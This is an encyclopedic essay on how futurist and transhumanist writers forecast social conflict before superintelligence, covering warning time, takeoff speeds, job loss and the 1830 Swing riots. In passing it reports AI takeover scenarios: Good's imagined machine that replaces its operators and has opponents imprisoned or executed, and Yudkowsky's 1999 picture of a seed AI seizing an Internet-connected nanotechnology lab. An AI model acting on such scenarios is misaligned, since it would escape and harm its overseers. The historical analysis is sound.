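# Forecasts of social conflict in the years before superintelligence, in futurist and transhumanist writing

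## What the early writers meant by the approach of superintelligence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Since the early 1990s, a loose circle of mathematicians, philosophers, programmers and science-fiction writers has argued about how people would behave in the last years before one exists, which is a separate question from what it would do afterwards. Some expected the most turbulent period in human history, with mass unemployment, attacks on laboratories and perhaps a world war. Others expected a calm transition, or one too quick for anyone to panic.

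The wording of the definition is close to that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His post to an email list, *FAQ: superintelligence* (Bostrom, 1998), reserved the term for an intellect far ahead of "the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. Such an intellect could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or a human brain with extra circuitry, and it need not be conscious. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do what no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one human brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. By the same standard, a program that outperforms every mathematician but has no social skills does not qualify. Very capable machines could therefore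 unsettle a society for years without meeting the definition.

Much of the discussion was among transhumanists. In an FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) described transhumanism as a movement to fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason, above all with technologies that would end ageing and enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. Many transhumanists expected superintelligence in the first half of this century.

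"The Singularity" is a less precise term. The meaning relevant here comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses the term for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and we have to discard our older models of the future. Other people soon applied it to any graph that rose steeply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer and essayist, kept to Vinge's meaning and complained about the looser use on the same email list. His example, in *Re: What is the singularity?*, was a curve of world population that runs to infinity in 2029, which has nothing to do with intelligence.

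The forecasts of conflict are about a transition period that begins when people widely see superintelligence as near and ends when it exists.

### The writers and their texts

The usual starting point is I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would be far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed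 to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one before 2000.

He had sketched the same idea in 1959, and in 1970 he proposed an association to study the implications, hoping that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Both facts come from Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of the early arguments up to 1993, in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky had helped to found.

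Vinge came next, using the word "singularity" on a panel in 1982 and in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. In the *Omni* piece, he wrote that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, because only a setback on that scale would keep the world intelligible. He developed the idea further in the 1993 essay for a NASA symposium.

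By then the Extropians, a largely libertarian group of transhumanists around the Extropy Institute in California, had an email list. It opened in 1991 and became the place where people tried out most of these ideas. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity* (1996), Yudkowsky, at seventeen, used the list to announce an essay that advised getting to the Singularity as fast as possible. Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, posted his definition there two years later.

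The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the subject to a mass readership with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In 2000, Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* for giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. Hugo de Garis, who worked on evolvable hardware and "artificial brains", predicted a war over whether to build godlike machines in *The Artilect War* (2005). Vinge had second thoughts, or at least wanted to examine the alternative. His list of his nonfiction, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline belongs to a later stage, when people had begun to write the history of the argument as well as continue it.

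Very little of this writing is conventional research. Good's paper appeared in a scholarly series, but it is mainly about a theory of how the brain works. Bostrom's 1998 paper appeared in a journal of futures studies and deals with dates and computing power. Most of the discussion of social conflict is in mailing-list posts, web essays, talks and popular books, whose writers seldom had data on riots or wars. A mailing-list post is good evidence of what a person believed on a certain day but poor evidence that the belief was correct, so its argument has to be judged on its merits.

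This material deserves less weight for three other reasons. The writers read and quoted one another, so when several of them agree, they may be repeating one person's opinion. They also changed their minds quickly. On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky offered a scheme with a target date of 2010 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, and he later added a note that much of the document had become obsolete since July of that year. Finally, part of the record is missing because subscribers to the Extropians list had agreed to keep its early years private. Muehlhauser dated the start of the public archive to 1998, but conceded the error after a reader, Wei Dai, pointed out that it also holds posts from 1996 and 1997. About five years of the debate are still unavailable, including the months when Vinge's essay first circulated.

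The dates Good forecast and Yudkowsky targeted have passed without superintelligence. Bostrom's forecast (the first third of this century) and Vinge's are still open. The missed dates are a reason not to rely on these writers' confidence, though they don't refute arguments about how people would behave as superintelligence approached.

### Vinge's picture of the approach

Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the past thirty years, and readers can at least check a prediction that has fixed dates. At the end of 2026, four years of Vinge's range remain.

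Vinge then asked how awareness of the Singularity would spread, and first answered that for a while it would hardly spread at all. Critics of machine intelligence would "have good press", and would partly deserve it, since it was probably foolish to expect a machine to equal a person before hardware equalled the brain. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines thought hardware parity was ten to forty years off, between 2002 and 2032. One minority believed the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume. If so, the computers of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion, and the Singularity might never come.

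If sceptics keep getting good press until computer hardware matches the brain, public expectation of superintelligence can build only between that point and its arrival. Vinge thought there would be such a gap, because the software would take many false starts and would probably need hardware well beyond the human level, but he did not say how long it would last. Bostrom's 1998 calculation gives some idea. He put the brain's capacity between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, taking the lower figure from Hans Moravec's study of the retina and the upper from multiplying neurons, synapses and firing rates. Supercomputers would pass the lower mark between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024, and leading AI laboratories would have machines of that class within another ten years. The gap before 2030, the end of Vinge's forecast range, could therefore last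 a couple of decades on the low estimate, but there might be scarcely any gap on the high one.

Vinge wrote that "we should see more symptoms" of approaching superintelligence as time passed. He said science-fiction writers already felt that an opaque wall stood across the future, and that other artists would come to feel it too. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs, and ideas to spread ever faster, so that even the most radical would soon be commonplace. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to spread through the culture, but by 1993 the delay seemed to him "more like eighteen months". He added that he might be losing his imagination with age. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), the slightly changed version published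 in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, omits the remark about eighteen months.

His own idea is a fair test of this, and it spread more slowly. In the science-fiction dictionary, the quotations for "Singularity" from 1983 to 2001 all come from science fiction, its magazines, or popular writing about science and the future. In 1994 one such magazine mocked people who talked excitedly about the Singularity and considered genetic engineering obsolete. The first quotation from a general magazine of culture and politics is from *The New Yorker* in 2011, twenty-eight years after *Omni*. The comparison is rough, because lexicographers collect such quotations to date a word and not to measure public opinion, but the lag is far longer than eighteen months.

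In the sentence that matters most for the later debate, Vinge writes that the Singularity will "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs" until everybody takes the notion for granted, yet may still come as a great surprise when it happens. Both can be true, because people can accept that superintelligence is coming and still be wrong about the month, or the decade. Vinge thought that even the researchers might be surprised, and imagined one of them protesting afterwards that all the earlier models had been catatonic and that the team had only been adjusting some parameters.

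Vinge's account of the approach to superintelligence is mild compared with what others made of it. He describes displaced workers and, in a later passage, governments that might be "in deadly fear" while competition carries the work forward anyway, but he does not mention riots, a crash or war. Writers who predicted upheaval before the Singularity had to add to his account, usually with a claim about how frightened or ambitious people act when they believe the stakes are unlimited.

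### Before the event and after it

Vinge insisted that nobody could see past the Singularity, calling things "completely unknowable beyond that point" in a 1995 interview with *Wired* (archived by Elon University). His claim covers only what comes after the Singularity, though readers sometimes took it as a reason to stop thinking about the whole subject. Until then, the actors are people with ordinary motives, and what historians and economists know about people still applies. Asking whether a dismissed accountant will vote for a ban on AI, for example, requires no understanding of superhuman minds.

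Much that sounds like social conflict also falls outside the approach of superintelligence because it happens after superintelligence exists. In 1970 Good imagined a machine that first chose its own operators, then replaced them with robots, and then had the "neo-Luddites" ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. (A neo-Luddite is someone who opposes new technologies on principle; the label is often hostile.) The story includes human opponents and repression, but the machine is already in charge. Bostrom's warning in 2003 that a carelessly designed superintelligence could cause human extinction also concerns this later period.

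In practice, it may be hard to tell when superintelligence has arrived. Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: in computers, in large networks together with their users, through very close links between people and computers, and through biological improvement of the brain. He thought the routes involving people and networks were already under way, mostly without their developers noticing. If superintelligence came through small improvements to people and their tools, no particular day would mark its arrival. The beginning of the transition period is even vaguer, since it depends on how many people hold a belief and how firmly.

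### Conflict from technology and conflict from expectation

The early writers often did not distinguish between two kinds of causes of conflict before superintelligence. Some causes require only new technology, while others also depend on what people believe about superintelligence. If an engineering firm buys better design software and dismisses half its draughtsmen, they may march on the town hall even if neither they nor the owner has heard of superintelligence. Similarly, a group that obtains a new weapon can use it whatever anyone believes about superintelligence.

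Other causes of conflict, including panic, depend on people believing that superintelligence is near. Suppose a government believes a rival's laboratory is a year away from superintelligence, concludes that the winner will be beyond challenge for ever, and bombs the building. The attack happens before any superintelligence exists, and it would happen even if the laboratory was on the wrong track and would never have succeeded. Belief also comes first in a 1966 passage by the British writer C. Maxwell Cade, which Muehlhauser reprints. Political leaders "slowly come to realize" that such machines can exist, and only then do they face a choice between handing decisions to a machine and submitting to a nation that has done so.

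A simple way to tell conflicts caused by the technology from those caused by the forecast is to imagine the same machines in a world where no one had thought of superintelligence, and ask whether the conflict would still break out. The draughtsmen would still march, but the government would not have the same reason to bomb the laboratory. Many real cases are mixed. A man who has lost his job to a program will probably be angrier if he also believes that every other job is about to go, so both the technology and the forecast contribute to his anger.

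The two groups call for different evidence. For conflict caused by technology, the relevant evidence is what the machines can do, how fast firms and armies adopt them, and who loses as a result. For conflict caused by expectation, the machines' capabilities matter less than what people think is coming and whether they act on it, since many people hold alarming beliefs about the future without changing how they live. The number of people who must be convinced also varies, from a handful in one capital for a first strike to millions for a bank run or a mass movement.

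The surprise Vinge described affects the two groups unequally. If hardly anyone expects superintelligence when it arrives, draughtsmen may still have lost their jobs along the way, but no war to prevent it will have started, because nobody saw a reason for one. Even a correct expectation can do harm only if it spreads, and people organise or arm themselves, before superintelligence arrives. In August 1999, a member of the Extropians list wrote that reaching the Singularity meant crossing a "sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Singularity?* (1999) that it would all be over before anyone had time to panic.

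## Whether there would be time to react

If Yudkowsky was right that superintelligence will arrive before anyone has time to panic, many of the forecasts of conflict will be wrong. Mass unemployment could still come first, but a movement to ban AI, a run on the banks or a raid on a rival's laboratory can happen only if the people who expect superintelligence have time to act.

### The warning-time condition

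A group that comes to believe superintelligence is near can take part in a conflict caused by that expectation only if it has enough time to organise and act before superintelligence first exists.

*R* varies widely. In 1914 the European powers went from an assassination to a general war in under six weeks, but their general staffs had spent years on the mobilisation plans. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The European Union took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024, to turn its proposed AI Act into law. The West German Greens formed a party in 1980, entered parliament in 1983 and joined a federal government only in 1998.

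If people came to believe that superintelligence was coming only a few weeks before it arrived, there could be panic but little time for politics. Savers could empty their accounts, crowds could gather, and a president could use existing powers. An air force could bomb the laboratory if it was already on a target list. A legislature could pass only a bill drafted beforehand, and nobody would have time to build up a party or negotiate a treaty.

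A year is long enough for emergency laws, a general strike, sabotage, an ultimatum followed by war between states with standing armies, and perhaps an election on the issue, but probably too short for a treaty with inspectors. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats takeoffs of such moderate speed as the turbulent ones. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the book as saying that a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a fast one can be over in minutes. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would leave time for campaigns and treaties, while in a fast one it could be too late before anyone noticed anything. In a moderate one, he thought, groups would compete for position with little time to solve coordination problems.

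Ten years would be enough time to form new parties, rearm, build alliances and, if governments wanted it, agree on the treaty. The ideological war de Garis predicted would need about that long, and he claimed that alarm would come before the machines were clever. But people could also get used to the idea in that time, so a longer gap makes more kinds of conflict possible without making conflict steadily more likely.

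*B* differs between groups, which complicates the arithmetic. A cabinet that reads intelligence reports may reach the belief years before voters do. Another complication is that people act on the gap they expect, which may be wrong. If superintelligence is forty years away and a government thinks it is two years away, its arrival will not cut the crisis short.

### The exchanges of 1997 and 1999

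The Extropians argued about this in October 1997, after a subscriber to their list asked about *The Spike*, a book on the Singularity by the Australian writer Damien Broderick. Dan Clemmensen, who had predicted in May 1996 that the Singularity would come within a decade, explained that Broderick had built the book around an earlier discussion on the list. Some members expected a "spike", an abrupt change that would probably start with a small group of people. Others expected a "swell", which would take longer and involve more people from the beginning. Yudkowsky replied that he was the more radical of the two. He thought that once the Web had woken up as a superhuman mind, the rest could take "considerably less than two weeks" if somebody had connected a protein synthesis machine to it.

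The next day Clemmensen complained that the list spent too much time on economics and politics. He argued that neither would change significantly before the Singularity, because "there's not enough time, even if the event occurs in 2025". Yudkowsky disagreed within the hour, saying there could be "world-shaking developments for up to a year before Singularity". He also thought a superhuman mind might appear without warning and take everything over, or that nanotechnology or enhanced human intelligence might come first and persist for years.

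Yudkowsky added that acceleration would also give governments more than enough time to change drastically, because so much would happen by 2025 that the year would be "well into the 22nd century" by the standards of 1974. This argument is weak because elections, court cases and parliamentary terms don't speed up, even though inventions may. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought considers a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, a law that takes three years to pass would take effect after the equivalent of thirty years of change.

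That afternoon Clemmensen conceded that the era before the Singularity "may be chaotic" and said he would gladly discuss what technology was likely to do, but the talk of taxes, welfare and libertarianism frustrated him. He argued that moving to a libertarian or any other substantially different society would take so long that events would overtake it, and that the existing system was good enough to last until then. He thought people should try to predict the technical upheavals and soften their consequences.

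Clemmensen and Yudkowsky disagreed less than they seemed to. Clemmensen was talking about revolutions, for which *R* is long, and Yudkowsky about a year of shocks from new technology. Neither asked what the public would believe during those shocks. Presumably a year of working nanotechnology would convince many people that more was coming.

Yudkowsky also offered a date, 2008. He estimated that between 1980 and 1995 the expected time of the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2020. The forecast was moving a year earlier with each year that passed, and at that rate the predicted date would be the current year by 2008. He called this his "oddest calculating method yet". Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, objected that the Singularity "stays about 20-30 years in the future". If Yudkowsky's pattern holds, people who think they have twenty-five years to react have half that. If Finney is right,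 the Singularity will always seem decades away, and people may reasonably stop listening to warnings about it.

In the same message, Yudkowsky named heavy investment as an advance sign. He expected several years to pass before "Big Money" went into Singularity development, and then gave two-to-one odds that either the Singularity or "worlddeath" would follow within two years. Microsoft reportedly invested ten billion dollars in OpenAI in January 2023, and nearly four years later neither has happened. His odds allowed for this result, but it suggests that heavy spending gives a longer warning than he thought.

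By August 1999 Yudkowsky's account no longer included the year of shocks. When a subscriber asked what people meant by surviving the Singularity, Eugene Leitl answered that times might become too interesting "for monkeys to survive", and that reaching it would mean passing through turmoil. Yudkowsky replied "Untrue" and listed what it would take: a planetary computer network, some open-source code for a seed AI (his term for an AI that starts below human level and improves its own design), and a poorly secured laboratory at the nanotechnology company Zyvex that somebody had left connected to the Internet. The network would supply computing power, and the laboratory would supply a means of building things. He ended with "Or at least that's the idea", so this was partly a forecast and partly a plan he hoped to see carried out.

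Since 1997, Yudkowsky had described the last step as short. He later dropped the period of visible change before it, and his view of who would do the work shifted too. Two days after the reply to Leitl, he wrote that speeding up AI took only "a desktop computer, a compiler, and an excellent mind", whereas quantum computing needed a big, expensive laboratory. Outsiders cannot see a few volunteers at their desks the way they can see heavy spending. He had said in 1997 that his own computer would probably be enough for the programming, if only he knew how to do it, but at that time he treated a sudden awakening as one possibility among several.

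Others on the list were less sure. Billy Brown thought the outcome depended on how hard intelligence was to program. If it required opaque data structures that no human could make sense of, AI would progress slowly. If comprehensible programming techniques were enough, an AI could understand its own workings and improve very fast. He thought the slow case was somewhat more likely. Leitl thought that AI written by hand would never matter, and proposed evolving it on massively parallel hardware. His method was closer to how today's leading systems are made, which is by training on enormous amounts of hardware. Their builders can hardly hide the data centres, so a surprise from a desktop computer is much less plausible than it looked in 1999.

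### Hard and soft takeoff

"Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" were already in use and are better terms than "spike" and "swell". In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within hours to months, and in a soft takeoff this takes years. Vinge used both terms in September 1998, in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson edited. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) describes how Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge responded, and the argument then moved to the Extropians list for two weeks.

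Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on the outcome. His first was a very hard takeoff from fine-grained distributed systems, which are networks of a great many small processors. His second was no Singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The amplification of human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as a single superorganism. Vinge thought Metaman would probably bring a very gentle takeoff.

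On this ranking, the most likely outcome gives almost no time to react once it starts, and the second most likely gives people nothing to react to. The outcomes that might leave years for conflict are tied for third. Even in those cases, Vinge warned, intelligence amplification could catch the public unaware by emerging from research that did not seem relevant.

Vinge contrasted soft and hard takeoffs more sharply in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. A soft takeoff would take years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended. A hard one might take less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors", and begin like an avalanche or an earthquake. Yet one of his examples was a hard takeoff at the chaotic climax of a military arms race. The arms race would itself be an obvious precursor, at least to the governments in it, and they could go to war before the takeoff began.

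His grounds for expecting a hard takeoff were weak. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quoted, he relied partly on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the Internet within minutes in 2003, and partly on the rise of humans among the other animals. But a worm copies itself without becoming more intelligent, and the rise of humans, though fast for evolution, took many thousands of years.

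The speed of a takeoff does not by itself determine how much warning people get. A takeoff starts at human-level AI, but people can start to believe one is coming decades earlier. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought it much harder to get from the machines of the time to human-level AI than from there to superintelligence, so the first stage might take quite a while and the final stage perhaps "a matter of days rather than years". If so, people could become alarmed at any time before human-level AI, and the last few days would hardly matter for politics. Conversely, even a soft takeoff gives no useful warning to people who do not believe in it until it is over.

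### The later case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, made the best-known later argument for a slow takeoff. Christiano (2018) reasoned in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build an AI slightly worse than superintelligence first. That AI would bring almost as much economic growth and military capability, so superintelligence would arrive in a world that less capable machines had already transformed.

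Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

A takeoff might also be hard to see coming. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a simple case in which AI can replace people perfectly and its output triples every year. Total output, human plus AI, first doubles within one year when AI output grows from 100% of human output to 300%, because the total rises from two units to four. AI output was a third of human output one year before that doubling began, a ninth two years before and about 1% four years before. Over those four years, AI growth alone nearly doubles total output,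 and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow by Christiano's test, but anyone who waited for AI to reach a tenth of the economy before worrying would have about two years until the one-year doubling began.

Economic output is only one possible warning sign. Voters may react to a frightening demonstration, and generals to a weapon, long before either shows up in economic statistics. In 2021, Yudkowsky commented live on Christiano's essay, and the two then debated it. Their transcript records an unresolved dispute about what the world will be like before superintelligence exists, which is the question that matters for social conflict.

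### Who expected what by the end of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the public was aware of the prospect, at least in the United States. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. On 8 October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which most people believed that AI could destroy humanity.

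These figures measure worry but don't show when people expect harm. Someone who says AI is developing too fast may be thinking of job losses or faked videos. According to Brian O'Neill, a computing dean at Quinnipiac, Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Just before the midterm elections, Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported on a study that asked about superintelligence by name, in which over half of US voters opposed companies building it. Voters can oppose superintelligence without expecting it soon, though, and the demands so far are moderate. CBS News (2026), in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not to stop it.

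Industry leaders gave a clearer sign that they thought time was short. Ortutay and Sanders reported that even the heads of companies building the most advanced AI were calling for a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up. In effect, they wanted a longer gap because *R* is long for a legislature, though their call for delay is compatible with many dates. President Trump resisted because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

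Forecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one well-known test. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

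The direction of the experts' error matters for the warning-time condition, even though a medal in mathematics is not superintelligence. If people underestimate progress, *B* comes late and the gap shrinks. A five-year error like the experts' would halve a ten-year gap and eliminate a one-year gap.

On this evidence, Yudkowsky's 1999 picture has failed in its strict form. Millions of people became alarmed before superintelligence existed, and some of the most closely watched companies in the world are working on it. Clemmensen's expectation that existing politics would last has held so far, in the sense that the main AI powers still have the systems of government they had in 1997. A long approach followed by a very quick last stage, as Bostrom described, remains possible. So does Vinge's scenario, in which the public takes the idea for granted but still gets the date wrong. World output has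 come nowhere near doubling in four years, so Christiano's test remains unresolved.

Conflicts that take only weeks or months to organise have already had enough time to start since the alarm of 2026, if alarm was all they required. Whether slower ones, which depend on new parties or long rearmament, will have enough time depends on when superintelligence arrives, which nobody can know yet. Staff at the leading companies also have more time to react than legislators or voters, because they work with new models first.

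## Job loss and unequal adaptation to rapid change

Unemployment depends less on warning time than most other routes to conflict, because dismissed workers can march without having heard of superintelligence. The argument that lost jobs lead to conflict has four steps. Machines take over paid work, the people who did it lose income or standing, they blame somebody, and they organise. The law professor Edward Rubin, in *Beneficial Precaution*, covers the whole distance in two sentences. If a Singularity finds us unprepared, he writes, a large part of the workforce will be unemployed and unemployable, and the disruption that follows seems "certain to destroy democracy". (By Singularity he means the point at which machines design, build and operate other machines, which could come well before superintelligence.)

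"Certain" is too strong, because the argument can fail at any of its four steps. If each step had an even chance of holding, all four would hold one time in sixteen. But the steps are not independent. In a town where a third of the adults have lost their jobs, it is easier to agree on a culprit and to get people to a meeting. Small job losses may therefore lead to no conflict even if large ones lead to a great deal.

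### From better tools to falling wages

In 1993 Vinge predicted that automation would displace increasingly skilled workers. He wrote that symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design had already relieved people of most low-level drudgery, and that truly productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". He expected the old predictions of "true technological unemployment", or joblessness that arises because machines do the work more cheaply, to finally come true as the Singularity approached. Keynes had written of technological unemployment in 1930, but most workers displaced in the six decades since then had found other work. Vinge did not explain why workers would fail to do so this time.

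A year later, Robin Hanson supplied a mechanism in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), which imagined that people learn to scan a brain and run it as software before they can write an intelligent program from scratch. Such an "upload" would think and work like the person scanned, and anyone with a spare computer could copy it. In Hanson's example, if a contract lawyer's copies can earn more than their living costs, including repayments on a loan for their hardware, lenders will finance copies and some uploads will agree to make them. This continues until the wage for contract law is close to the lowest that any capable upload will accept. A handful of willing uploads is enough to cause this, and many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the number of lawyers has risen. Hanson added in a footnote that janitors should be safe for longer than programmers, since the early uploads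 would lack ordinary bodies.

Inexpensive copies of an uploaded lawyer could push wages down in the years before superintelligence, since an upload of an ordinary lawyer would not be superintelligent. Any AI that matched a person at her job and cost little to copy would have the same effect.

In September 1998, Hanson announced a formal economic model to the Extropians, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998), in which machines can replace workers outright. Growth could then be ten or more times faster, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices. The abstract of Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adds that wages rise while computers do only the few jobs they are best at, because they make the remaining workers more productive. Replacement can outweigh this effect only later, when computers do most jobs. This matters for unrest because, if the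 model is right, workers would see no sign in their pay that wages could later fall.

The historical record so far does not support Hanson's forecast. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, acknowledges that two centuries of automation have raised average wages without causing lasting mass unemployment. He still thinks it highly plausible that wages will eventually fall below what a person needs to live, because land and energy are limited while the supply of artificial workers is not. In the shorter run, he thinks better technology could make human labour productive enough to hold wages up.

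Hanson expected total wealth to rise even if wages collapsed, so people who owned shares or property could stop working and still get richer. For those who owned nothing, he proposed taxing the uploads and compensating the losers. He acknowledged that somebody would have to identify the losers, and that political systems have often failed to strike such bargains. He also warned that uploads might revolt if they were taxed especially heavily, so a government would have to collect enough to calm the losers without provoking the uploads.

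Hanson thought a ban on uploads was the more natural political response to job loss. Voters already got upset about foreign workers who competed for their wages, he wrote, and would react worse to "machine-people" with strange values. Unless every country joined the ban, somebody would develop uploads anyway. Computers would be cheaper by then, so the transition would be more sudden and more unequal.

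The FAQ that Bostrom wrote for the World Transhumanist Association discusses another kind of inequality. If only the wealthy can at first afford a treatment that raises intelligence, they will become more intelligent and then wealthier still. Bostrom thought it misguided to ban the technology for that reason. He preferred progressive taxation and publicly funded services, including education, computers in public libraries and genetic enhancement covered by social security. He conceded that technology can only increase the income available and does not settle how much of it a society should redistribute.

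These remedies would keep people who lose their work from also losing their income. But legislatures need time to enact them, and they do less to protect social standing, so a surgeon with a generous pension may still resent the machine that operates in her place.

### Whether people can keep up

A second line of argument does not depend on unemployment. In *Future Shock* (1970), the American journalist Alvin Toffler claimed that people can take only so much change in a given time, and that beyond this limit they suffer stress and disorientation. He compared the condition to a traveller's culture shock, but occurring in one's own society. The sociologist William Ogburn had already blamed social stress on sectors of society changing at different speeds. Toffler added that people's surroundings can change faster than they can respond, so rapid change may do harm even when people welcome its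 direction. He predicted a "massive adaptational breakdown" unless people learned to control the pace of change, and saw the "free-floating violence" of the late 1960s as an early sign of this breakdown.

Toffler admitted he was appalled by how little anyone knew about adaptation. His diagnosis also leaves unclear who would fight whom. According to Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, the educators Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman had used "future shock" in 1963 to mean "social paralysis", which suggests inaction rather than riots. Gioia argues that the opposite of what Toffler forecast happened. Rich countries have since absorbed the personal computer, the Internet and the smartphone without the kind of breakdown Toffler described.

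The selected posts of the *Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) include a short exchange between Extropians on the same question. On 7 September Hal Finney suggested that laboratories might soon produce ideas "far faster than they can be incorporated into society as a whole". Some people would push forward as fast as they could, others would hang back, and still others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide in opposite directions, and added that it "often resolves itself catastrophically". Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been a limiting factor in economic growth.

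Hanson was right about the past, and his argument is partly reassuring. If firms, courts and households can absorb only so much change in a year, most of a flood of inventions will have to wait. But he did not answer Finney's fear. He quoted the message as far as "hold society together" and left out the remark about catastrophe. His precedent also comes from slow-growing economies. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years, but in the same reply Hanson allowed, for the sake of argument, that computers might come to dominate the economy and double it every two years. Nobody has experience of absorbing change that fast. Hanson's view has held up better in the 28 years since, but if growth does take off shortly before superintelligence, his precedent will no longer apply and Finney's worry will be more relevant.

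Finney's picture is also flawed, because he sorted people by how eager they are to adopt new technology, and many of those who fall behind never had the choice. English farm labourers, for example, lost their winter work when farmers adopted the threshing machine.

### The threshing machine and the riots of 1830

The best evidence on whether job loss leads to violence concerns those labourers. Threshing, which separates grain from husk, had provided up to half of a farm worker's winter income. Horse-driven threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, riots broke out in Kent under the name of a mythical "Captain Swing". More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities followed across 45 counties.

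In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) set out to measure how much threshing machines contributed to riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in official farming surveys, and matched both to records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes where machines had spread. Winter unemployment was also about two percentage points higher in parishes where machines had spread.

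That comparison alone could mislead. For example, farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected whether farmers bought machines but had no other connection with riots, and chose soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow in heavy British clay. Parishes with lighter soil bought more machines and had more riots in 1830, though they had not been more unruly before. By this estimate, one extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots over three years.

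The figure looks implausibly high beside an average of 0.3 riots per parish, probably because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever advertised one. If the same held everywhere, each recorded machine would represent about nine real ones, and the effect would fall to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

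Nearly three quarters of the parishes with machines had no riot, and Caprettini and Voth offer some evidence on why. In the half of the country closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. A labourer near Blackburn, for example, could look for work in a mill. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons and families could no longer keep a cow there. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because the comparisons are simple and don't use the soil method. The results fit the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between people who leave a bad situation ("exit") and people who stay and protest ("voice").

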